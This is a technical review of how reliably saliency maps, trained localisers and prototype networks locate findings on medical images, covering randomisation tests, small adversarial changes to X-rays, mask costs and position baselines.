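Weight randomisation changes the model and leaves the image unaltered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) argues that a network's weights hold what it learned, so a map that is useful for finding faults in the network should change when the weights do. For a simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation.

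To test whether a map depends on a network's weights, researchers compare a map from the trained network with a second map of the same image, made after replacing the weights with random ones. They randomise all the weights at once, in stages through the network, or in a single layer. According to Wang and colleagues, the methods whose maps hardly depended on the weights included guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Arun and colleagues have since applied the test to medical images.

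Passing the test doesn't show that a method's maps are meaningful. A method that turned the weights into meaningless specks would pass, because new weights would give new specks. Failing seems more serious, since a map that stays the same for an untrained network can't show what training taught it, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when tested on images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, and it highlighted the right one. It may have failed earlier because the photographs contained one prominent object that any network, trained or not, would pick out.

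### Small changes to the image

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, change X-rays by amounts too small to notice easily, without leaving visible holes. They test whether the map changes, as it should, when a small change reverses the prediction (sensitivity), and whether it stays the same when the prediction does (robustness).

Zhang and colleagues' measure, prediction-saliency correlation, is the correlation across images between the change in the prediction and the change in the map. They compute both changes as Jensen–Shannon divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They count any correlation above 0.5 as high, and a value of 1 means the prediction and the map change together.

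They used 191,229 frontal X-rays from CheXpert, 202 of them for testing, and trained a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-152 to detect five findings. For the sensitivity test, an optimisation program looked for small changes that reversed the prediction but kept the map the same. For the robustness test, it looked for changes that kept the prediction but pulled the map towards a square in the top right corner. The results for Grad-CAM were:

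| Test and network | AUROC before and after | Similarity to the original map | Prediction-saliency correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, DenseNet-121 | 0.88, 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity, ResNet-152 | 0.88, 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Robustness, DenseNet-121 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Robustness, ResNet-152 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

None of the other six methods had a correlation above 0.26 in either test. Zhang and colleagues also took images altered to fool their own networks and ran them through a commercial prototype whose workings they couldn't see. Its average AUROC fell by 8.6%, while its maps stayed very similar (above 0.88, where 1 means identical). The effect was much smaller than on their own networks, but it shows that the problem can carry over to such a system.

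Two radiologists then trained on 150 labelled pairs of original and altered X-rays, and tried to pick the altered image in each of 270 test pairs. One was right on 121 pairs (44.8%) and the other on 63 (23.3%). Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, and 63 is too far below that to be chance. The second reader may have seen a difference and consistently picked the wrong image. Zhang and colleagues take the result to mean that the changes are hard to spot, but it doesn't show that they were invisible.

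The low correlations are also weaker evidence against the maps than they seem. The program searched for images on which the map and the prediction did not change together, so the results describe the worst case rather than ordinary variation between patients. A map that stays the same while the prediction reverses also isn't necessarily wrong. If the program weakened the evidence for a collapsed lung where the classifier had found it, the map should still highlight that place, and rescaling the map would hide the loss of evidence.

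The robustness results are harder to explain away because the program moved much of the map towards an arbitrary corner without affecting the classifier's accuracy. A doctor looking at that corner would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

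## The case for training a model to localise instead

If a clinic needs to know where a pneumothorax is, it can train a segmentation or detection network to find it instead of relying on a classifier's heatmap. Training penalises such a network for getting the location wrong, which training on image-level labels alone does not do.

Arun and colleagues favour training a model to localise. They point out that saliency maps were never meant for segmentation or detection, and they call clinical researchers' use of them for those tasks dangerous. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Diagnosis* that regulators treat software that classifies as computer-aided diagnosis and software that locates as computer-aided detection. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other.

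### Eight saliency methods against trained localisers

Arun and colleagues used two public chest X-ray collections, one with masks for pneumothorax (10,675 images) and one with boxes for pneumonia (14,863 images). They set aside about a tenth of each for testing, including 246 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. They trained two classifiers on each collection, an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet-121.

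They then tested Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, plain input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated Gradients, and XRAI. XRAI divides the image into regions and adds them to the map in order of their Integrated Gradients attribution.

The study has four criteria:

- localisation, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve
- sensitivity to randomising the network's weights
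- repeatability, the similarity of maps from two separately trained networks of the same design
- reproducibility, the similarity of maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121

For localisation, Arun and colleagues used a U-Net (a standard segmentation network) and a RetinaNet (a standard detector) as the high baselines. For the low baseline, they averaged all the expert pneumothorax masks in the training and validation sets and used this average as the map for every test patient, without using the classifier or the patient's X-ray. The average has high values wherever pneumothoraces are common. They did the same with the pneumonia boxes.

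| Map | Pneumothorax (masks) | Pneumonia (boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, the worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The trained localisers did significantly better than all eight saliency methods on both collections. XRAI was the only saliency method that beat the average mask. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average mask, so by this measure it located a pneumothorax about as well as a single picture of where they usually occur. On pneumonia, it came second among the saliency methods but still scored below the average box.

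The advantage of training a localiser was much larger for masks than for boxes. The average box reached 78% of RetinaNet's score, while the average mask reached only 35% of the U-Net's. Boxes are bigger and simpler in shape, so they are easier to match. The U-Net's score was itself only 0.404, so its masks were also often far from the expert's outline.

The comparison is also uneven, because the U-Net was trained on the masks of 1,931 positive X-rays and the classifiers had only labels. The comparison shows how much training on masks improves localisation, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps are bad explanations.

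### The best localiser failed the randomisation test

To pass the randomisation test, randomising the network's weights had to change a map at least as much as switching to a different X-ray would. Arun and colleagues measured the change with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. They set each method's limit for similarity at the average between its maps for 50 random pairs of X-rays.

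| Method and finding | Similarity after randomising | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, pneumothorax | 0.430 | 0.435 | Pass |
| Grad-CAM, pneumonia | 0.369 | 0.542 | Pass |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.814 | 0.631 | Fail |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.723 | 0.646 | Fail |

Grad-CAM's pass on pneumothorax is practically a tie, given a standard deviation of about 0.1. Its pass on pneumonia is much clearer.

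Anyone choosing a method by its overlap with expert masks would have chosen XRAI, but its maps from a trained and an untrained network were more alike than its maps of two different X-rays. This is probably because XRAI takes its regions from the image, so their shapes stay much the same whatever the network has learned. A method can therefore score well on localisation partly because its regions follow the anatomy.

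Training did affect which regions XRAI highlighted, since its maps agreed significantly better with the experts when they came from the trained network than from the random one. However, in an earlier, shorter paper on the same pneumonia collection, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured overlap with Dice and found no significant fall for XRAI after randomisation. They also flipped training labels at random and retrained the network. Grad-CAM was the method most sensitive to both changes.

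### Two networks, two maps

Two U-Nets trained separately on pneumothorax gave nearly identical outputs, with an average similarity of 0.976. XRAI had the highest repeatability of the saliency methods, at 0.643. On pneumonia, XRAI scored slightly higher than the two RetinaNets, at 0.836 versus 0.802.

Grad-CAM scored below 0.5, the study's low baseline, for consistency between two networks on pneumothorax and above it on pneumonia, whether or not the networks shared a design. It was less consistent than the trained localisers on both collections. Arun and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to the coarse grid, because a change in one cell alters a large patch of the enlarged map.

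The U-Net figure probably overstates how closely the model's outputs agree, because a segmentation output is dark over most of the image and two of them will look alike even if their small bright regions differ. The 0.5 baseline is just the midpoint of the scale.

Whether inconsistency counts against a heatmap depends on what the heatmap is for. Two classifiers can reach the same answer from different features, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the interpretations don't have to match. But retraining a network doesn't change where the air is in a patient's chest, so if a clinic uses the map to find that air, a map that highlights a different place after retraining is a problem.

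### Segmentation models that take prompts

Newer segmentation models can outline an object they were not specifically trained to find, given a prompt such as a box or a few words. The best known is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), and MedSAM is a medical adaptation of it. If they worked without help, a clinic could get outlines without drawing its own masks.

Two recent studies scored such models and classifier maps on the same scans. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Activation Map Rectification for Weakly Supervised Volumetric Segmentation*, used MRI scans from several public collections. Atad, Marka and colleagues (2025), in *Hide-and-Seek Attribution*, used CT scans of cancer that had spread to the spine, where it can build up bone, destroy it, or do both. The Dice scores were:

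| Study | Target | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Promptable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Brain tumour (BraTS) | 0.235 | 0.281 | SAM 3: 0.482 |
| Gu and colleagues | Brain tumour (MSD) | 0.215 | – | MedSAM-V2: 0.133; SAM-Med2D: 0.306 |
| Gu and colleagues | Prostate | 0.143 | – | MedSAM-V2: 0.036; SAM-Med2D: 0.252 |
| Gu and colleagues | Left atrium of the heart | 0.059 | – | MedSAM-V2: 0.022; SAM-Med2D: 0.148 |
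| Atad and colleagues | Bone-forming lesions | 0.42 | 0.41 | MedSAM: 0.45 |
| Atad and colleagues | Bone-destroying lesions | 0.21 | 0.33 | MedSAM: 0.52 |
| Atad and colleagues | Mixed lesions | 0.48 | 0.33 | MedSAM: 0.32 |

The promptable models usually did better than Grad-CAM, but most of the scores are poor. In the spine study, Otsu's method, applied to the brightness of the scan without a neural network, beat Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and MedSAM, scoring 0.74 on bone-forming lesions and 0.56 on bone-destroying ones. Grad-CAM was better than Otsu's method at overlapping the right bone-forming lesions, with a detection score of 0.79 against 0.68, but it outlined them badly.

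A promptable model needs a prompt that shows where the target is. Atad and colleagues note that MedSAM needs a precise box and cannot distinguish diseased from healthy tissue without further training. In their tests, it often outlined dark marrow or the whole vertebral body. Text prompts are a poor substitute for a box. In *MedSAM3* (2025), SAM 3 with only a text prompt scored 0 on three of four medical benchmarks and 0.22 on the fourth. With an image prompt as well, it scored between 0.71 and 0.83.

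In *Utilizing Segment Anything Model for Assessing Localization of Grad-CAM in Medical Imaging*, Kellener, Ngo and colleagues (2023) hoped to use SAM in place of expert annotation when scoring heatmaps. The original SAM missed some brain tumours. It gave usable outlines of malaria-infected cells only when prompted with boxes drawn by experts, so it still needed expert annotation.

A heatmap can supply the prompt instead. When Gu and colleagues drew boxes around the bright areas of refined Grad-CAM maps and gave them to MedSAM, Dice on the BraTS scans was 0.484, about twice the score of Grad-CAM alone. Combining maps from different slices of the same scan, replacing implausible maps with those from neighbouring slices, and running the process twice raised it to 0.633. The method still fails on very small targets, because Grad-CAM highlights too large an area around them. It also depends on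 existing masks, since MedSAM was trained on a large collection of them, although it requires no new ones.

General-purpose AI models are another alternative, but the 2025 models localised findings less accurately than Grad-CAM. Gosai and colleagues laid an 8×8 grid over the CheXlocalize X-rays, told each model which finding was present and asked for the cell that showed it best. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time, averaged over nine findings, compared with 59.9% for the benchmark's Grad-CAM maps and 80.1% for radiologists. The scoring rules differed slightly, since a model's cell counted as correct only if at least half of it lay inside the mask. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models may well do better.

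None of these three studies tested a network trained on masks of the same finding, the approach Arun and colleagues recommend. Atad and colleagues cite a fully supervised spine study with Dice scores of 0.71 for bone-destroying lesions and 0.61 for bone-forming ones, but that study used different scans.

### The cost of masks

The obvious objection to training a model to localise is that someone has to draw the masks. *Learning to segment images with classification labels* (2019) describes a pathologist who spent about 20% of the examination time identifying the cancer and 80% drawing its boundaries. Among the medical imaging datasets it reviews, classification datasets averaged 49,000 images and segmentation datasets averaged 358. A clinic that wants to locate fourteen findings would need masks for all fourteen, whereas Grad-CAM gives a map for any finding the classifier already predicts.

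Boxes are quicker to draw than full masks and may often be enough to train a model. *Prompt learning with bounding box constraints for medical image segmentation* (2025) trained a segmentation method on boxes alone, using five collections of ultrasound, MRI and CT images. The method performed about as well as the best methods trained on full masks, and beat them on half the tasks. But most of those tasks involved organs, which have clearer edges than many lesions.

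For some findings, reference masks would be unreliable even with a large budget. In the spine study, a second radiologist missed 25% of the bone-destroying lesions that the first had marked and added 45% more. A network trained on either reader's masks would learn to mark lesions as that reader does.

### Locating the finding and explaining the prediction

A more basic objection is that a second network doesn't explain the first. Suppose a classifier relies on chest drains and a separate U-Net outlines the air. For a treated patient, the screen shows a correct label and a correct outline, with no sign that the label came from the drain. A Grad-CAM map might have shown that the classifier was relying on the drain, but Arun and colleagues acknowledge that such a map would score poorly on their localisation measures.

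Qiu found a similar conflict when combining a classifier's map with a second map from a network trained without disease labels. In an exploratory analysis, the combined map overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes than the usual maps did. It was also the least faithful of the three maps tested, as measured by occlusion.

One option is to drop the classifier and have the localiser make the diagnosis too. Arun and colleagues' localisers detected whether an X-ray showed the finding about as well as their classifiers did. For pneumothorax, the U-Net had an AUROC of 0.893, against 0.889 and 0.909 for the two classifiers. For pneumonia, RetinaNet had 0.949, against 0.936 and 0.927. When the localiser makes the diagnosis, the location and the diagnosis come from the same output, so they can't rest on different evidence. But the U-Net might still use a chest drain as a hint about where to outline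 the air, and its mask wouldn't show that.

Heatmaps may also rarely expose a classifier's mistakes in practice. Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers on ChestX-ray14 and examined 303,768 decisions from each, at the training hospital and at two outside sites in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. The detector's area under the curve never rose by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the link between concentration and correctness reversed from one hospital to another, which made the detector worse.

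That is strong evidence against using heatmaps to catch individual errors at a new hospital. It is weaker evidence against the use behind the shortcut argument, in which a developer looks through hundreds of maps and notices that many highlight the drain.

Atad and colleagues propose a method that both locates lesions and explains the classifier's score. A generative model first produces a healthy-looking version of the vertebra, and the places where it differs from the real scan become candidate lesions. The software then keeps one candidate at a time, replaces the others with healthy tissue and runs the classifier again. A candidate stays in the final mask if it alone accounts for at least half of the rise in the malignancy score. Without any masks in training, the method reached a Dice of 0.88 for bone-forming lesions and 0.75 for bone-destroying ones. However, it takes about 70 seconds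 per vertebra, and the lesion type must be known in advance. The classifier also works on the generative model's internal representation, so the method can't explain an ordinary classifier that a hospital already uses.

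## The case for prototype networks

A Grad-CAM map can highlight the edge of a breast mass without showing a radiologist what the classifier detected there. A smooth edge suggests a benign mass, and an edge with spikes running into the surrounding tissue suggests cancer. The map could look much the same whichever of these the classifier had detected.

The main complaint of researchers who favour prototype networks, which score an image by its similarity to learned parts of training images, is that saliency maps don't show what a network computes from the highlighted pixels. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning*. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of that paper, had argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models whose reasoning people can follow, instead of explanations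 of black boxes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) add in *Cross- and Intra-image Prototypical Learning for Multi-label Disease Diagnosis and Interpretation* that ordinary training doesn't penalise a post-hoc explanation for being wrong.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the same case in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 200 papers. Prototypes are one of several ways to build an explanation into a model. Another is to have the network predict named clinical features first, then the diagnosis from those features.

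### From image to score

Most medical prototype networks build on ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network". *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

The image first passes through the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as ResNet-34 or DenseNet-121. For a 224×224 image, they output a 7×7 grid with a list of 128 to 512 numbers in each cell. These are feature maps like the ones Grad-CAM uses, read cell by cell. Chen and colleagues call each list a patch, and z(p) denotes the patch at cell p.

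The network also stores a set of prototypes, ten per class in the bird study. Each prototype qⱼ is a list of the same length as a patch. The network computes the squared distance between the prototype and every patch, then converts it to a similarity:

dⱼ(p) = ‖z(p) − qⱼ‖²

sⱼ(p) = log[ (dⱼ(p) + 1) / (dⱼ(p) + ε) ]

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. Pooling then keeps only the highest similarity on the grid, and a linear layer adds up the results for each class c:

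sⱼ = maxₚ sⱼ(p)

S_c = Σⱼ w_cⱼ · sⱼ

Suppose an X-ray has four cells and the pneumothorax class has two prototypes, one from a training patient's rim of air and one from a chest drain. With ε = 0.0001, the numbers might be:

| | Rim of air | Chest drain | Heart | Other lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air prototype, squared distance | 0.10 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Air prototype, similarity | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
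| Drain prototype, squared distance | 1 | 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| Drain prototype, similarity | 0.69 | 3.93 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If both weights are 1 and the prototypes of other classes have no effect, the logit is 2.40 + 3.93 = 6.33, and the drain accounts for 62% of it. A reader who saw the two training patches beside these numbers would know that the network detected the air but relied more on the drain, whereas a Grad-CAM map might just be bright in both places.

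### Turning prototypes into real patches

Training has three stages. In the first, the convolutional layers and the prototypes are trained together, while the weights of the linear layer stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The training objective adds two terms to the classification error. One is lower when each training image has a patch close to some prototype of its own class, and the other is lower when the image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes.

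The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training image of the same class. Each prototype is then the list of numbers for a real patch, so software can show the reader that patch in its original image. The third stage adjusts the linear layer and pushes its negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling out other classes.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest logits are far enough apart. With m prototypes per class, the required gap is 2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ lies between 0 and 1 and limits how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, the gap is always above 13.8, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

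Adding prototypes to a network lowered its accuracy on the bird photographs by at most 3.5 percentage points, and accuracy rose for the two VGG networks.

### Which part of the explanation is exact

In a prototype network, the logit is exactly the weighted sum of the similarity scores, which is what Chen and colleagues mean when they describe the explanation as part of the classification. A CAM map can also account for the whole logit, but a prototype adds a training example to compare with the highlighted region.

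The displayed map is less reliable as an explanation. To show where a prototype matched, software enlarges the 7×7 grid of similarities to the size of the image, producing a prototype activation map. ProtoPNet also draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of the enlarged values. The network uses neither the enlarged map nor the rectangle to reach its answer. Treating the enlarged map as pixel-level evidence is therefore an interpretation, and it is no safer than with Grad-CAM.

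Pooling also makes the map an imperfect guide to the score. It keeps only the value of the best-matching cell, so a second bright area on the map contributes nothing to the prediction.

### Adapting prototypes to medical images

Barnett and colleagues built IAIA-BL (interpretable AI algorithm for breast lesions) for mammograms. They collected 1,136 images from 484 patients but excluded masses with two kinds of margin, one because it was rare and the other because it is a weak indicator of malignancy. That left 516 masses, about 77 of them for testing.

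IAIA-BL first compares the image with eleven prototypes to decide whether the margin is circumscribed (smooth and well defined), indistinct or spiculated (spiky). It averages the few best matches for each prototype instead of using only the best one. A second linear layer converts the three margin scores into a malignancy score:

malignancy = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated

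Barnett and colleagues trained this layer separately so that the malignancy labels could not affect how the network classified margins. *Proto-Caps* similarly learns visual attributes of lung nodules, each with its own prototypes, and then predicts malignancy from those attributes.

The other change is a loss that uses expert annotation. In 30 training images, a radiologist marked the exact parts of the margin that mattered. The other images had only a coarser outline of the lesion. Let m be 0 on the marked pixels and 1 elsewhere, and let PAMⱼ be the activation map of prototype j. For each annotated image, the loss is

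Σ ‖m · PAMⱼ‖ over prototypes of the correct margin type + Σ ‖PAMⱼ‖ over all other prototypes

The product is pixel by pixel, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The first term penalises activation outside the marked area, and the second penalises any activation by a prototype of the wrong type.

The share of strongly activated pixels inside the lesion was 0.94, compared with 0.51 for ProtoPNet. The loss directly trains for much of this gain. It also acts on the enlarged map, so it controls which cells match a prototype but not which pixels affect those cells.

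For margin type, IAIA-BL's AUROC was 0.951, about the same as the 0.947 of an ordinary VGG-16. For malignancy, IAIA-BL's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists' estimates and 0.87 for a VGG-16 that could use anything in the image. With so few test images, the confidence intervals overlap widely.

*MProtoNet* (Wei, Tam and Tang, 2023) applied prototypes to 3D MRI scans of 369 patients to distinguish high-grade from low-grade brain tumours. Its network has an extra branch that produces an attention map for each prototype, with values from 0 to 1 on a 16×16×12 grid. The network multiplies the features in each cell by the cell's attention value, averages the results over the grid, and compares this single average with the prototype. An MProtoNet prototype therefore represents the attended region of a training scan, which may be much larger than one patch.

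Two additions sharpen the attention. Soft masking replaces each attention value a with 1/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))), which turns 0.3 into 0.12 and 0.7 into 0.88. The online-CAM loss trains the attention branch to predict the tumour grade by itself, which requires only image-level labels.

MProtoNet's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two grades, was 0.858. The same network without prototypes reached 0.865, and the difference was not significant. A ProtoPNet adapted to these scans was about as accurate, at 0.868, but less than 1% of its highlighted area lay on the tumour. Building a map into the classifier therefore doesn't ensure that the map highlights the lesion. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) thought MProtoNet's maps could be more precise and designed a successor, *MAProtoNet*, that works at several scales.

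Chest X-rays pose a different problem because one image often shows several findings. If an X-ray shows both a mass and edema, training may attach a mass prototype to a patch of edema, since the labels don't include locations. Wang and colleagues designed CIPL (cross- and intra-image prototypical learning) to separate findings that appear in the same image.

CIPL pairs an X-ray with another that shares one of its labels. For example, both might show a mass, while the second also shows a nodule. CIPL compares every patch of the first image with every patch of the second, then rebuilds each image's grid of patches as weighted averages of the other's patches, giving the closest matches the largest weights. Features of the mass should survive this step because both images contain them. The network then has to predict only the shared label from the rebuilt grids. CIPL also makes two altered copies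 of the same X-ray and penalises differences between their similarity maps.

On ChestX-ray14, CIPL's mean AUROC over fourteen findings was 0.828, compared with 0.809 for ProtoPNet and 0.825 for the best conventional classifier in the comparison. But Wang and colleagues chose how to alter the images by monitoring performance on the test set, so CIPL's 0.003 lead over the conventional classifier means little.

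CIPL also has 50 prototypes per class, or 750 in total. A doctor could look through IAIA-BL's eleven prototypes in a few minutes. A score that depends on 50 comparisons is much harder to follow, though it may be just as exact.

### Accuracy beside explanation quality

Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, report both accuracy and localisation for networks that sort chest X-rays into healthy, sick without tuberculosis, and active tuberculosis. GRAPE extends CSR, an earlier prototype network, and PIP-Net is another prototype design. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. The figures are averages over three training runs, except for the plain ResNet-50, which has one:

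| Network | Macro F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 0.993 | – |
| GRAPE, all layers trained together | 0.990 | 0.091 |
| PIP-Net | 0.964 | 0.053 |
| GRAPE, trained in stages | 0.845 | 0.117 |
| CSR, trained in stages | 0.706 | 0.077 |

Khanbayov and colleagues conclude that training all layers together improves accuracy but worsens localisation. The difference in accuracy is large, but the hit rates are all very low and vary a lot between runs. When they repeated the comparison with five runs, GRAPE trained in stages had a slightly lower hit rate than CSR (0.080 against 0.094), and the difference was not significant.

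GRAPE is more accurate than CSR, but its scores are also harder to explain. CSR ends in a linear layer, so a reader can see how much each prototype added to the score. GRAPE replaces this with a nonlinear layer, so its score no longer splits into separate contributions from each prototype.

GRAPE's area was 0.954 on the deletion test, where a good map should score low, and 0.886 on the insertion test. The classifier evidently stays confident with most of the X-ray missing, in which case neither test is very informative about the maps. Khanbayov and colleagues don't claim that the maps are faithful, and they warn that prototype explanations can look clinically plausible without being faithful.

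Researchers also disagree about whether to train the features and the prototypes together. Some methods add prototypes to a trained classifier, which would let a hospital keep the model it has. *OPAL* (2026) objects that these methods cannot improve the features they explain, so the prototypes can only be as good as those features. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a study of gastrointestinal images, keeps the features fixed. It argues that if everything trains together, one can't separate the quality of the prototypes from changes in the rest of the network.

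### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Telling a doctor that one patch looks like another helps only if the network's measure of similarity matches the doctor's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) showed that it may not. The network measures the distance between lists of numbers from its convolutional layers, and those layers are as hard to interpret as in any other network.

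Hoffmann and colleagues searched for tiny changes to bird photographs, at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, that would make a prototype match the wrong place. In one example, a ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach and still named the species correctly. With ResNet-18, the search succeeded for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 199 of 200 photographs. Zhang, Chao and colleagues moved Grad-CAM maps on chest X-rays in much the same way, so this weakness is not specific to prototypes.

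Their second experiment is more worrying because it needs no attacker. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which people barely notice. The ResNet-18 version then classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when those of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. The model had learned to use compression as a shortcut, but the explanations still pointed to parts of the bird and gave no useful sign of this.

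Something similar could happen in a hospital if most X-rays with a pneumothorax came from one portable machine. The air prototype in the four-cell example might then match a new X-ray largely because both images contain noise from that machine. The screen would show two rims of air side by side, and a doctor would probably find the comparison convincing. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the problem more serious in medicine than with birds, where anyone can spot an absurd match.

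They also tested remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the first attack from 99.5% to 34.0%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. To counter the compression shortcut, they compressed training images at random across all species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs rose to 76.3%, and the similarity scores became steadier, though not completely stable. This second remedy only works for a shortcut that the developers already suspect.

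Another response is to give the reader more information about each match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) estimates how much a prototype depends on hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation. A radiologist could then learn that a match to a spiculated mass depends more on texture than on shape. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show several training patches for each prototype so that the reader can work out what they share, such as a particular shade of blue. Extra examples wouldn't expose the JPEG shortcut, though, because people can hardly see the compression.

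## How much of a score comes from position, size and thresholds

Heatmaps that are always bright in the same part of the chest can score well against expert masks without responding to any lesion, if lesions tend to lie there. This is fairly easy on chest X-rays because technicians position every patient in much the same way, so the heart is always near the middle of the image and fluid around the lungs usually collects at the bottom. A localisation score therefore means little until we know what score we would get by using the same heatmap for every image.

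### Position controls

A position control is a region of the same size as the model's own region, placed without regard to the finding. Suppose an X-ray is 100 units wide and 100 high. The expert's box is 10 by 10 for a nodule and 40 by 30 for an enlarged heart. The heatmap gives a 20 by 20 box for the nodule and a 60 by 50 box for the heart, and each contains the expert's box. To make the controls, we keep the size of each heatmap box and move it. The IoUs might be:

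| Position of the heatmap's box | Nodule | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Where the heatmap put it | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Shifted 20 units to the left | 0 | 0.27 |
| At random | 0 | 0.20 |
| At the centre of the image | 0 | 0.31 |

At an IoU threshold of 0.1, all four boxes count as correct for the heart. The heatmap's success there is no evidence that it responded to the heart, because a box that large is hard to misplace. Its IoU for the nodule is lower but is much better evidence that it responded to the nodule.

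A control box can succeed by luck on a single image, so the comparison needs many images. McNemar's test uses only the images where one box succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't show which box does better. Suppose the heatmap's box alone succeeds on seven images and the control alone succeeds on none. If position made no difference, the probability of a split this one-sided would be about 1.6%, the same as that of seven coin tosses all landing the same way.

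The practice of comparing heatmaps with the centre of the image comes from work on everyday photographs. In 2016, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* used the centre as a baseline in its pointing game. The centre scored 69.5% on one collection, where CAM scored 80.8%. On a second collection with more crowded scenes, the centre scored 27.7% and CAM scored 41.6%.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, proposed a standard protocol with a baseline that gives every photograph the same map, a bright spot in the middle that fades outwards. Averaged over three image collections, this baseline scored 52.3 and CAM scored 63.8. They also retested five later methods whose papers had reported large gains over CAM. When each method was tuned with the same number of annotated images, the best of the five beat CAM by only 0.2 points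 on average. An extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), reports similar averages of 50.5 for the centred map and 64.5 for CAM.

A centred map is a slightly different test from a moved copy of the model's box. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) points out that a centred bright spot can produce a centred box of any size, depending on the threshold. The centred map can therefore use whatever size suits the data, while the moved copy keeps the model's size, even if that size is a poor one. A heatmap could beat this size-matched control and still lose to a fixed box of a better size.

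Baselines that ignore the image have also done well on medical scans. Arun and colleagues found that an average of the expert masks outscored most saliency methods, and *endoExplain* (2026) includes a centred map in an audit of colonoscopy classifiers. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, studied networks that classify a whole CT scan and give each slice an attention value meant to show how much that slice mattered. In both chest and abdominal scans, a bell curve centred on the middle slice picked out diseased slices better than the learned attention did, because slices near the middle are more likely to show disease.

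Harvey and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed each network's attention towards a bell shape around the attention's own centre. With this penalty, the networks located the diseased slices better than the fixed curve did.

### Results on chest X-rays

Qiu applied size-matched controls to the 984 expert boxes in ChestX-ray14, which cover eight findings. For each finding, the comparison uses whichever control scored highest: the shifted box, the random one or the centred one. A box counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.1. The results for DenseNet-121, averaged over the eight findings and three training runs, were:

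| Map and overlap measure | Accuracy of the map | Accuracy of the strongest controls | Findings on which the map beat its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, IoU | 0.484 | 0.371 | 2 of 7 |
| CAM, intersection over the predicted box | 0.490 | 0.392 | 2 of 7 |
| Grad-CAM, IoU | 0.533 | 0.363 | 4 of 7 |
| Grad-CAM, intersection over the predicted box | 0.547 | 0.406 | 3 of 7 |

Boxes in the wrong place reached 77% of CAM's IoU-based accuracy and 68% of Grad-CAM's. The number of findings won also stayed between two and four on the other two networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny.

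The last column counts out of seven findings because Qiu left out enlarged hearts. The fixed-box control for CAM had an accuracy of 1.000 on them, measured by intersection over the predicted box. Leaving them out lowers CAM's average from 0.490 to 0.417. The 99% accuracy for enlarged hearts in *ChestX-ray8*, with the same overlap requirement, is probably due more to the heart's size and position than to the heatmaps.

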